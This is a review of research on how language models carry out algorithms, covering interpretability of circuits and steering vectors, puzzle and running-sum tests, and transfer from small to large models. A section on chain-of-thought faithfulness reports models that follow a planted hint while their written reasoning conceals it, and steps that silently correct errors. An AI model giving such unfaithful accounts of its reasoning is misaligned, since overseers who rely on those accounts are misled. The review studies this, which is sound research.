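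Adding two vectors can sometimes combine the operations they trigger. In one task, the prompt lists two paths, one ending in A and the other in V, and gives rewards of 65 for A, 15 for V and 75 for Y, which isn't on either path. The right answer is A, the end node with the higher reward. Adding a vector for "find the end node" to a vector for "compare rewards" let Llama 3 8B do this task without examples almost as well as with them. The same method failed in some of the other models.

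### How far to trust the labels

Reading thousands of tokens by hand is slow, so Lippl and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the clusters. For each cluster, it received 50 tokens, each with the 15 tokens on either side, and wrote a phrase of at most ten words. The researchers report strong agreement with their own labels, but for the main set of 46 clusters they list only six of their own labels for comparison. Some matched well, such as "compute distance", which GPT-4o labelled "Summation and accumulation of path costs". It labelled the nearest-neighbour cluster "Selecting best path based on edge weights", which would also describe an exact search for the shortest route. It labelled one of the two comparison clusters "Proposed alternative routes".

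Other automated labels are too vague to identify a step. Three different clusters are labelled "Edge weights in path calculations", and when a language model sorted the 46 clusters further, it attributed eight to punctuation, names and other features of the writing. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o was given only the text, so it could describe what the model was writing about when a cluster was active, but not what the internal vectors did. For example, the "compare or verify" cluster was mostly active on the total length of a route. Only its position before later checks, and then the injection test, suggested that it promotes checking. The automated labels are therefore useful for choosing what to test, but only a few clusters have been tested.

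The clusters were more informative about overall strategy. On the travelling salesperson problem, Phi-4's solutions fell into two groups. In one, the model set out to check every route, and in the other it guessed. Phi-4-Reasoning usually started with a nearest-city route and then tried to improve it, making many more comparisons and checks. Training for reasoning therefore seems to have moved the model away from an exact but laborious algorithm towards a heuristic that it could correct.

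### Longer prompts, few repeated steps

Mechanistic research now extends beyond arithmetic and grammar to longer and more varied tasks. Chen and colleagues' logic problems have about 16 tokens and Hong and colleagues' about 36, not counting the worked examples, compared with four for "36 + 59 =". The solutions in *AlgoTrace* typically run from 500 to 6,000 tokens. One study covers 11 rules of logic, and another covers four kinds of problem.

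Researchers have moved to longer texts, but the number of steps they have explained has grown much less. The logic problems need one or two hops, and the tree of rooms is two steps deep. Both tasks also use template prompts with letters for names, which few people would type. The AIME problems are the most natural of these tasks, since people wrote them for other people to solve, but the explanation of how models solve them is also the coarsest. A vector can make Phi-4 start adding up distances sooner, but an explanation of how it adds them has to come from the studies of four-token sums.

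## How large models perform when they must execute an algorithm

Outside researchers can't patch the internal vectors of closed commercial models, but they can test any model's behaviour by sending it prompts. They choose a task with a known procedure and vary the length of the input, the wording of the question or the things it mentions, while keeping the procedure the same. The pattern of errors is evidence about how the model does the task.

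Counting the items in a list is a simple example. A person counting one by one will occasionally slip, so mistakes become more likely as the list gets longer, but 100 cities are no harder to count than 100 chemicals. If a model counts cities well and chemicals badly, its accuracy depends on the kind of item, which a counting algorithm would ignore. If a model is always right up to 50 items and always wrong beyond that, it has probably reached a limit of its training or design, because random slips would make accuracy fall gradually.

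### How small errors add up

Even a model that follows the right algorithm is likely to fail on long inputs if it sometimes makes mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects them, then it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

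Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability *s* is approximately

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For a 50% chance of success, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests with short tasks therefore understate progress. If accuracy falls faster than *p*ⁿ, which assumes independent errors at a constant rate, the model is making errors more often as the task goes on.

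An older explanation for failures on long tasks is that models never learned the procedure. Dziri et al. (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching parts of the calculation to patterns memorised in training. According to *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025), the models succeeded mainly when those parts were common in the training data and failed badly when they were unfamiliar. *Faith and Fate* predates reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering.

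### Four puzzles and a collapse

In June 2025, a group at Apple put reasoning models through a similar test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move *n* disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
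| River Crossing | ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for *n* = 3 |
| Blocks World | rearrange stacks of *n* blocks | roughly proportional to *n* |

The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained any illegal move.

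On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and they used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which require 127 and 255 moves. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had most of their token budget left.

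Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle, so a constant rate doesn't explain the collapse. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50, which implies an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would fail almost half of its attempts with five disks, which take 31 moves, but Claude was nearly perfect with five. In one comparison, it made its first mistake after more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12.

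The same model failed River Crossing with only three pairs, usually after about four moves. In one published chain of thought for two pairs, it wrongly flagged a rule violation after sending both actors across, although both agents were still on the other bank. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. If so, familiarity affected the results more than the number of moves did.

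In the most direct test of execution, they gave the models the algorithm. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi moves all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the others on top of it. Moving the smaller stack is the same problem with one disk fewer. For three disks, numbered from the smallest, the procedure gives seven moves:

| Move | Disk | From | To |
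|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left | right |
| 2 | 2 | left | middle |
| 3 | 1 | right | middle |
| 4 | 3 | left | right |
| 5 | 1 | middle | left |
| 6 | 2 | middle | right |
| 7 | 1 | left | right |

Including the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt didn't help, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them. But the puzzle is a textbook exercise, and a model that already knows the algorithm gains nothing from having it in the prompt.

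To answer this objection, they repeated the test with the less familiar Checker Jumping and again found no real improvement. However, the pseudocode for that puzzle has the model try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so the second test is weak evidence of how well models execute a fixed sequence of steps.

### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

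Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of it written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures. They removed these cases from a revised version of their paper, but the models had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

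Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, the list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that models stopped early on purpose, and cites an output with a note that it would stop to keep the answer short. This may explain some incomplete answers, but it doesn't explain wrong moves early in a solution.

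Random token sampling doesn't explain the collapse either. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it has many chances to pick a bad one in a long answer. When Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

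Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Lawsen takes the result as a sign that the models' reasoning was intact and that only the format had held them back.

Zhang cites the same experiment to support nearly the opposite conclusion, that models can describe a procedure but can't reliably carry it out. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but correctly explained how to compare decimals when asked. The program supports Zhang's description better than Lawsen's, because an ordinary computer would execute the moves and the model could have recalled such a well-known program from its training data.

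Zhang goes further and attributes the gap to the transformer architecture, arguing that it can't implement exact symbolic operations. The small models that add modulo 113 or trace paths up trees are counterexamples, at least for inputs of limited size. Zhang's analysis also excludes models that use tools or written reasoning.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no search and no knowledge of puzzles. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. For example, if the words are "apple" (17), "chair" (−5) and "river" (40), the correct answers are 17, 12 and 52. The model can see its previous answers, so each turn requires only one lookup and one addition.

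The first tests used openly available models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without a chain of thought. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be at most about 95.5% per step, well below its accuracy on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required the same knowledge from every model.

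When a model keeps a running total over many turns, its accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because its earlier answers contain mistakes. Researchers separated these causes by replacing the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varying how many were wrong. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models they tested, which had over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the history contained more errors.

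An exact procedure for this task needs only the last total and the next number, so mistakes further back shouldn't matter. Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier mistakes lead to more because models are trained to predict text, and a text with many mistakes is likely to continue with more. They call this effect self-conditioning.

Errors in earlier answers did not make the Qwen3 models with extended reasoning less accurate, even when all of those answers were wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, which may be why. Deleting the history also helped the models without extended reasoning.

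In another version, the model received all the words at once and had to give the final sum. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, managed no more than six words. Reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
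| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected slip in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's to one in 540. GPT-5 evidently had a method that worked far beyond the point where the ordinary models failed. The score doesn't reveal the method, because a model would get the same sum whether it added the numbers one by one or in groups that it combined at the end.

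The results also support a narrower reading of the puzzle study, in which its reasoning models knew the right plan but failed while carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues argue for this reading because the models followed the plan for many moves. That seems plausible for the Tower of Hanoi but less convincing for River Crossing, where the models broke the rules almost immediately.

### Counting cities and counting chemicals

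The clearest test of whether content affects how a model carries out a procedure uses the counting task described above. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and symbols. The lists ranged from fewer than 20 items to more than 500, with vertical bars between items and no duplicates.

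Ríos-García and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst category:

| Model | Gap between best and worst category |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 points |
| Kimi K2 | 6 points |

The headline figure of over 40% therefore comes from a single model. Each category had only 80 lists, 20 in each of four length ranges. Chance alone could produce a gap of around ten points between the best and worst of six categories, so the result for Kimi K2 is no evidence of an effect and the result for DeepSeek-V3 is uncertain. The gaps for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are too large to attribute to chance alone.

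The researchers then looked for simpler explanations. Chemical names average 41 tokens and city names about three, so a list of chemicals is much longer than a list of the same number of cities. But large gaps remained when all the lists had about the same number of tokens. Telling the models which separator to look for, or putting a tag around each item, made little difference to the gaps for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

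They also asked the models to copy the list and add the tags themselves. Most models did this more accurately than they counted, which suggests that they could recognise the items but made mistakes adding them up. The exception was o3, the model with the largest gap. Its difficulty may therefore be in reading some kinds of items, like that of the small logic models of Lazić and colleagues, which had learned the steps of forward chaining but couldn't read new symbols.

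The word "semantic" in the title may also be too strong. In another test, the researchers shuffled the tokens inside each item, which destroyed most of its meaning. When the prompt named the separator, the results barely changed. Ríos-García and colleagues note in an appendix that this suggests the cause is the distribution of tokens rather than their meaning. Chemical names, for example, are full of brackets, digits and hyphens, which could make the task harder whether or not the model knows what the names refer to.

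The effect persisted when models reasoned for longer or used a tool. When o3 reasoned for longer, its accuracy barely changed and its gap tended to grow. In another experiment, the models could run Python code and then had to submit the list with its length. Their overall accuracy improved but the gaps widened, possibly because a model has to copy the items into its code before Python can count them, and it can make mistakes when copying several hundred addresses.

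Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models only approximate algorithms. Their results show that the complete process in o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, from reading the list to giving the number, is not an exact algorithm, but they don't rule out that one part of the process counts correctly for every input it receives.

### Queues, caches and number puzzles

Counting uses a single operation, but in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 35 operations across 20 data structures. Data structures are standard ways for a program to organise information. A queue, for example, releases items in the order they arrived, so if a program adds 49 and then 85 to an empty queue and removes one item, 85 is left. Each prompt explained the rules, and the model had to give the data structure's final state without using tools.

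GPT-5 solved every problem with ordinary queues, but only 52% of those with priority queues, which remove items in order of priority. On the hardest set of problems, the best model scored 0.46 out of 1. The problems were short compared with the running-sum test, with at most about 30 elements or operations in the main set. GPT-5 can therefore carry out thousands of simple additions and still fail at far fewer updates when they are more complicated.

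Reasoning training made a large difference on some data structures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 99% of the problems with stacks, where the last item added is the first to leave, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. But on caches that discard the least recently used item, R1 solved 16%, while GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, solved 85%. A model with a general ability to execute stated rules would probably have scores that varied less between structures. He et al. also report that reasoning models often failed to adapt to user-defined rules.

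Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, distinguish executing a known algorithm from searching for a solution. The models they tested did well on basic arithmetic but worse on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. From 2, 4, 6 and 6, one solution is (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. Rahman and Mishra write that the models consistently failed at this game. But OpenAI's o1 averaged 90% over four equal sets of problems, so it must have solved at least 60% of the games, even if it got every problem in the other three sets right. The paper also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among models tested by early January 2025, before Anthropic released it, so at least one label is wrong.

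### Tools, written steps and mathematics

A score means little unless it's clear what help the model had. The main results divide as follows:

| Task | Answer only | Written steps, no tools | Programs or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers from a dictionary | up to 6 words in one turn | 2,176 words (GPT-5) | not tested |
| Tower of Hanoi | not applicable, since the answer is a list of moves | failures from 7 or 8 disks | correct programs for 15 disks, in a few trials |
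| Counting list items | not tested separately | 41-point gap (o3) | higher accuracy, wider gaps |
| Data structures | not tested separately | 0.46 at best on the hardest set | better on familiar tasks, failures on unusual or realistic ones |

Written steps made the biggest difference, at least for running sums. Tools are harder to assess because the tests with tools measured different things. A model that writes a program has to specify the algorithm, and the computer executes it. He and colleagues found that models rarely benefited from reasoning about their own code without running it, which again suggests that writing a procedure and following one are different skills.

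The newest models tested in these studies came out in August and September 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do. GPT-5's lead over its rivals on running sums shows how quickly such results can become outdated.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested the same Claude and DeepSeek models on much harder mathematics, using problems from the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The reasoning versions outperformed the ordinary ones, yet they failed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which a patient child could do by following the instructions. Google and OpenAI have also entered systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where, as He and colleagues point out, the rules forbid code and proof software.

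These results are compatible because the tasks are hard in different ways. A competition problem may need only a few dozen steps, but the solver has to discover them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next move is always simple, and the hard part is making hundreds of moves without a mistake.

Neither kind of score identifies the algorithm a model used. A correct answer to a competition problem could come from a general method, from trial and error, or from a similar problem in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that some correct answers came from the training data, because the models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 exam. A wrong list of moves could also come from a correct procedure with a slip in it, or from a heuristic that happened to work on smaller puzzles. Patterns such as self-conditioning can exclude some explanations,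 but researchers would still need internal tests to establish the procedure, and those tests can't be run on closed models.

### What written steps reveal

The steps a reasoning model writes help it solve some tasks, but they may not be a full or accurate account of what caused its answer, so reading them does not replace internal tests. A model that can add only six numbers in one pass but hundreds with written steps is evidently using those steps, which, as the theory predicts, allow more sequential computation than a single pass.

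Trace faithfulness is how far the written steps reflect the computation behind the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break it down into four conditions:

- Changing a step should affect the conclusion.
- The conclusion should depend on the written reasoning, and not on some other cause that the text conceals.
- The text should mention every important cause.
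- The reasoning should be sound.

The last condition is debatable, as Barez and colleagues partly acknowledge, since a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models mention an important cause of their answers. They added a hint to a question, such as a statement that the answer is C, and this often changed the models' answer to the suggested one. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Otherwise, the written reasoning justified the answer on other grounds.

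Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests with hints can overstate the problem. An explanation that omits a hint is incomplete, but its steps may still have contributed to the answer. The results also may not carry over to long calculations, because a model can copy a suggested answer without any reasoning but has no such shortcut for adding several hundred numbers, unless the prompt supplies one.

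Written calculations can be unfaithful in other ways. Suppose a model is working out the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the longest side is 16, but then adds the correct length, 13, and gets the right answer of 30. Using 16 would have given 33, so the model must have obtained the 13 from a computation it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. They also cite Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying, although the model gave that explanation after answering.

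In a 2026 *AlgoTrace* experiment, injecting a vector made Phi-4 start adding up distances much sooner, which showed a closer connection between the text and the computation. At least some written steps therefore correspond to internal states that help produce them. The experiment did not test whether the final answer depended on what the model wrote.

Many researchers rely on written reasoning without such tests. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim or method depended on the written steps accurately describing the model's computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%. These figures are rough estimates because they rely on GPT-4o's classifications of partial texts.

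## Whether findings in small models carry over to large ones

Most detailed explanations of how language models compute come from models far smaller than the ones people now use. Outside researchers can't examine the strongest commercial models, so they need to know which of these explanations still hold as models grow. However, small models usually differ from large ones in other ways besides size.

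Parameter count is the obvious difference. Many small models have also learned a single task, while large ones learn from mixed text. The two may split numbers into different tokens. Large commercial models go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions or to reason at length, and many of them write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers' comparisons vary these factors in different combinations:

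| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| A one-layer model trained only on sums, and Llama 3 8B | parameter count, training data and tokenisation |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, adding three-digit numbers | mainly parameter count |
| Pythia-160M with and without pretraining, following a shuffle | training data |
| Gemma-7B, with one digit per token, and Llama 3 8B, with up to three | tokenisation, training data and details of the design |
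| Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, planning a round trip | post-training, and with it the amount of written reasoning |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning | written reasoning |

People usually have the first comparison in mind, but it is the hardest to interpret, because if Llama handles carries differently from the small adder, the cause may be something other than its size.

### One circuit at several sizes

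The cleanest test of the effect of size uses the Pythia models, which share a design, a training set and a training procedure. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They used four simple tasks: finding the indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

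For each task, the researchers used a fast approximate method to score every connection in the model, then took the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They also measured performance, without this analysis of connections, in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't need less training text to learn a task. Induction heads appeared in most models after about 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned to identify indirect objects more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

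The heads that did a particular job could change. In Pythia-160M, one name-mover head acquired its role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. The model's performance stayed stable because other heads compensated. Tigges and colleagues therefore asked whether the algorithm had changed too. They divided the indirect-object circuit into three links, from the heads that detect the repeated name to the heads that produce the answer. For each link, they used path patching to calculate

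share = effect of disabling the expected heads / effect of disabling everything that could play their part.

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They stayed fairly steady through the rest of training and were also high in the larger models. The steps of the procedure therefore seem to persist while the heads that carry them out change. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task).

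This is good evidence of transfer, but for a narrow claim. Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm over training for only one of the four tasks. Their measures were designed to detect a procedure they already knew, so they could miss a second one running alongside it in a larger model, and a share of 50% leaves plenty of room for one. The tasks were also easy enough for small models, and the researchers think harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may well show different trends.

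The model family also mattered. Some heads in GPT-2 small harm performance by lowering the score of the correct name, whereas similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong name. Pythia-160M, the smallest model with a working circuit, lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the others.

### An ability that smaller models lacked

Some abilities can't be studied in a small model because it doesn't have them. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, chose one of these for an early study of a large model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The model has to know the answer and also find the letter that stands for it. They compared three sizes of the model, scoring either the letter or the text of the answer:

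| Parameters | Correct letter | Correct text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The middle-sized model had learned some of the answers but couldn't match them to letters. On an artificial version of the task that required no knowledge, only the largest model did better than guessing.

The standard tools worked on a model of this size. The researchers identified 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs that together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all of them together transferred most of the model's performance from one question to another. The most interesting were attention heads they called "correct letter heads", which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it to the output.

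An analogy with induction heads in small models suggested a different mechanism, in which Chinchilla would copy each letter to the text of its answer, then find the right text and retrieve the letter from there. This gave the researchers a definite prediction to check, that the final heads would attend to the answer texts. The heads attended to the letters instead, so the analogy was wrong.

Lieberum and colleagues also studied how a correct letter head picks out the right letter. On ordinary questions, three dimensions of the signals that direct its attention were enough to reproduce its effect. These dimensions seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "second item". Position was only part of the explanation, however, because the labels also mattered. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of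 the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and these heads seemed not to help. The mechanism was therefore not a general algorithm for labelled lists.

The jump in accuracy at 70 billion parameters may also depend less on model size than it appears to. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and that the task isn't inherently hard for a network to learn. If so, a much smaller model might learn it from more examples.

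### Recent comparisons

Later comparisons across sizes have given mixed results. In Llama 3, swapping the neurons for one digit produced the predicted answer about half as often in the 70-billion-parameter model as in the 8-billion one. The larger model may depend less on its digit circuits, or it may have more backup components. Some weaknesses shrink with size, such as the collapse of unused token vectors in Gemma 3.

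Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, report a result that failed to transfer. They suspected that training a model to reason changes its output projections, the matrices that combine the outputs of each layer's attention heads before the layer adds them to the residual stream. In an ordinary mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced only the output projections with those of a version trained to reason. The model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from two correct answers (6.7%) to six (20%), one short of the reasoning version's seven (23.3%).

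In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same replacement made the answers longer but brought no notable improvement. Shao and Wu suspect that the rest of the larger model was incompatible with the new parts. They then switched to training only some of the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning. Training the output projections, along with the token vectors, output matrix and normalisation, matched full training on the AIME at 36.7%. On a set of difficult science questions, it reached 52.0%, against 59.1% for full training.

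The second test shows that changing these weights is nearly enough to teach the model the new behaviour, but it does not show that the behaviour is located in them. The results at 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters are therefore about different questions, and neither shows what procedure the model follows.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation can also transfer from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones within the same model. If a model succeeds because it computes certain intermediate variables, checking those variables should help predict when it will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

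One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. According to earlier research, the model compares the price with each bound separately and then combines the results. For a price of $5 and bounds of $3 and $7, both comparisons come out true. The method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. On familiar prompts, use distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the intermediate results.
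2. Run the model on a new prompt, for instance one with lira signs, and copy the values stored there into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the answers change as the explanation predicts. A high count suggests that the model computed the intermediate results properly on the new prompt, so its answer is probably right.

The researchers compared this method with a probe trained to recognise right answers and with the model's own confidence. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On the price task, the results were:

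| Method | Dollar signs | Lira signs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The probe was the best predictor on familiar prompts but lost most of its advantage when the currency changed. It had probably learned signs of success specific to dollar prices. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings with altered prompts. For indirect objects with names from another language, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence.

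These results suggest that the variables in a causal explanation still apply beyond the prompts used to find them. But the changes to the prompts were modest, such as typos, new wording or a different currency. The method predicts whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model will give, and it requires a good causal explanation. On familiar MMLU questions, where researchers know little about the mechanism, it predicted correctness slightly less well than the model's confidence did.

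*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares many models instead of many prompts. One of its tasks involves strings of brackets. Models trained on such strings are useful because different rules can fit the same training data. For example, if every training string is either properly nested or has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, a model could learn to check the nesting or just count the brackets. The two rules disagree about ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

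On familiar data, some trained models had attention heads whose patterns followed the nesting of the brackets. These models were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, and a similar relation held in a second task. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule and had no such heads. The researchers could also predict from attention patterns which rule held-out models would follow. This is a correlation across small models, so the heads could be a sign of the rule rather than its cause.

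Other results are less encouraging. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, researchers simplified models with methods such as clustering and dimensionality reduction, and found that the simplified versions were generally less faithful to the originals on new kinds of input. When the original could handle deeper structures than it had trained on, its simplified version sometimes failed and sometimes generalised better than the original. The three-dimensional account of Chinchilla's heads had a similar weakness.

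Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested prediction on less controlled behaviour. They built an automated system that searches for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompts. AI agents had to predict the effects of such edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The two results may differ largely because Huang and colleagues knew the correct procedure for their best tasks and had located its variables in advance, whereas nobody had done this for the behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied.

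### A competition on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition now under way, applies the same question to much harder mathematics. Participants judge whether a model that solves a problem would also solve altered versions of it. The models come from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest between AI systems.

Mathematicians working with the organisers turn each problem into a template and a short program. One problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. The program calculates the answer for other side lengths, so the organisers can generate new versions with known answers. They can also rename objects, add irrelevant information or introduce typos. In their published examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy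 on another fell from 60% to 30% after typos were added. The organisers chose these examples to show that such drops occur, so the figures don't indicate how common the drops are.

For each combination of problem, model and type of change, participants predict a label, which is 0 if the model solves the original problem but fails on most of the altered versions, and 1 otherwise. The score is the share of correct labels on a hidden test set. The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 for testing, with at least eight models, which gives about 240 test cases for each type of change.

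For the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would score 50%. A probe on the model's internal vectors reached 58% (±7.5), barely distinguishable from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons reached 69% (±10). The competition has no results yet. According to its website, submissions close on 25 October 2026, and the organisers intend to publish the final ranking in December.

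A team could score well without understanding the model, because the rules allow token probabilities and other statistics that require no explanation of the model's internals. The better of the two starting methods already uses such statistics. Even a perfect prediction of which answers will survive rewording would not show what algorithm produced them.

### When several explanations fit

Transfer is hard to establish if researchers can't settle on one explanation of the small model. For example, a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1 could work in at least two ways. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that only the first is true. Or it could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. The two procedures always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables, so patching should distinguish them.

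Findings in small models may not carry over to large ones. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks that compute simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation. They found that more than one circuit could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead of circuits, several algorithms passed the causal test in the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

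Sutter and colleagues made a more general objection in the same year. To test whether a network uses an algorithm, researchers need a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal vectors. Distributed alignment search uses a simple linear map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched the indirect-object algorithm to a language model with random weights that couldn't do the task. The match was possible because the map itself did the computation, as an overly flexible probe can.

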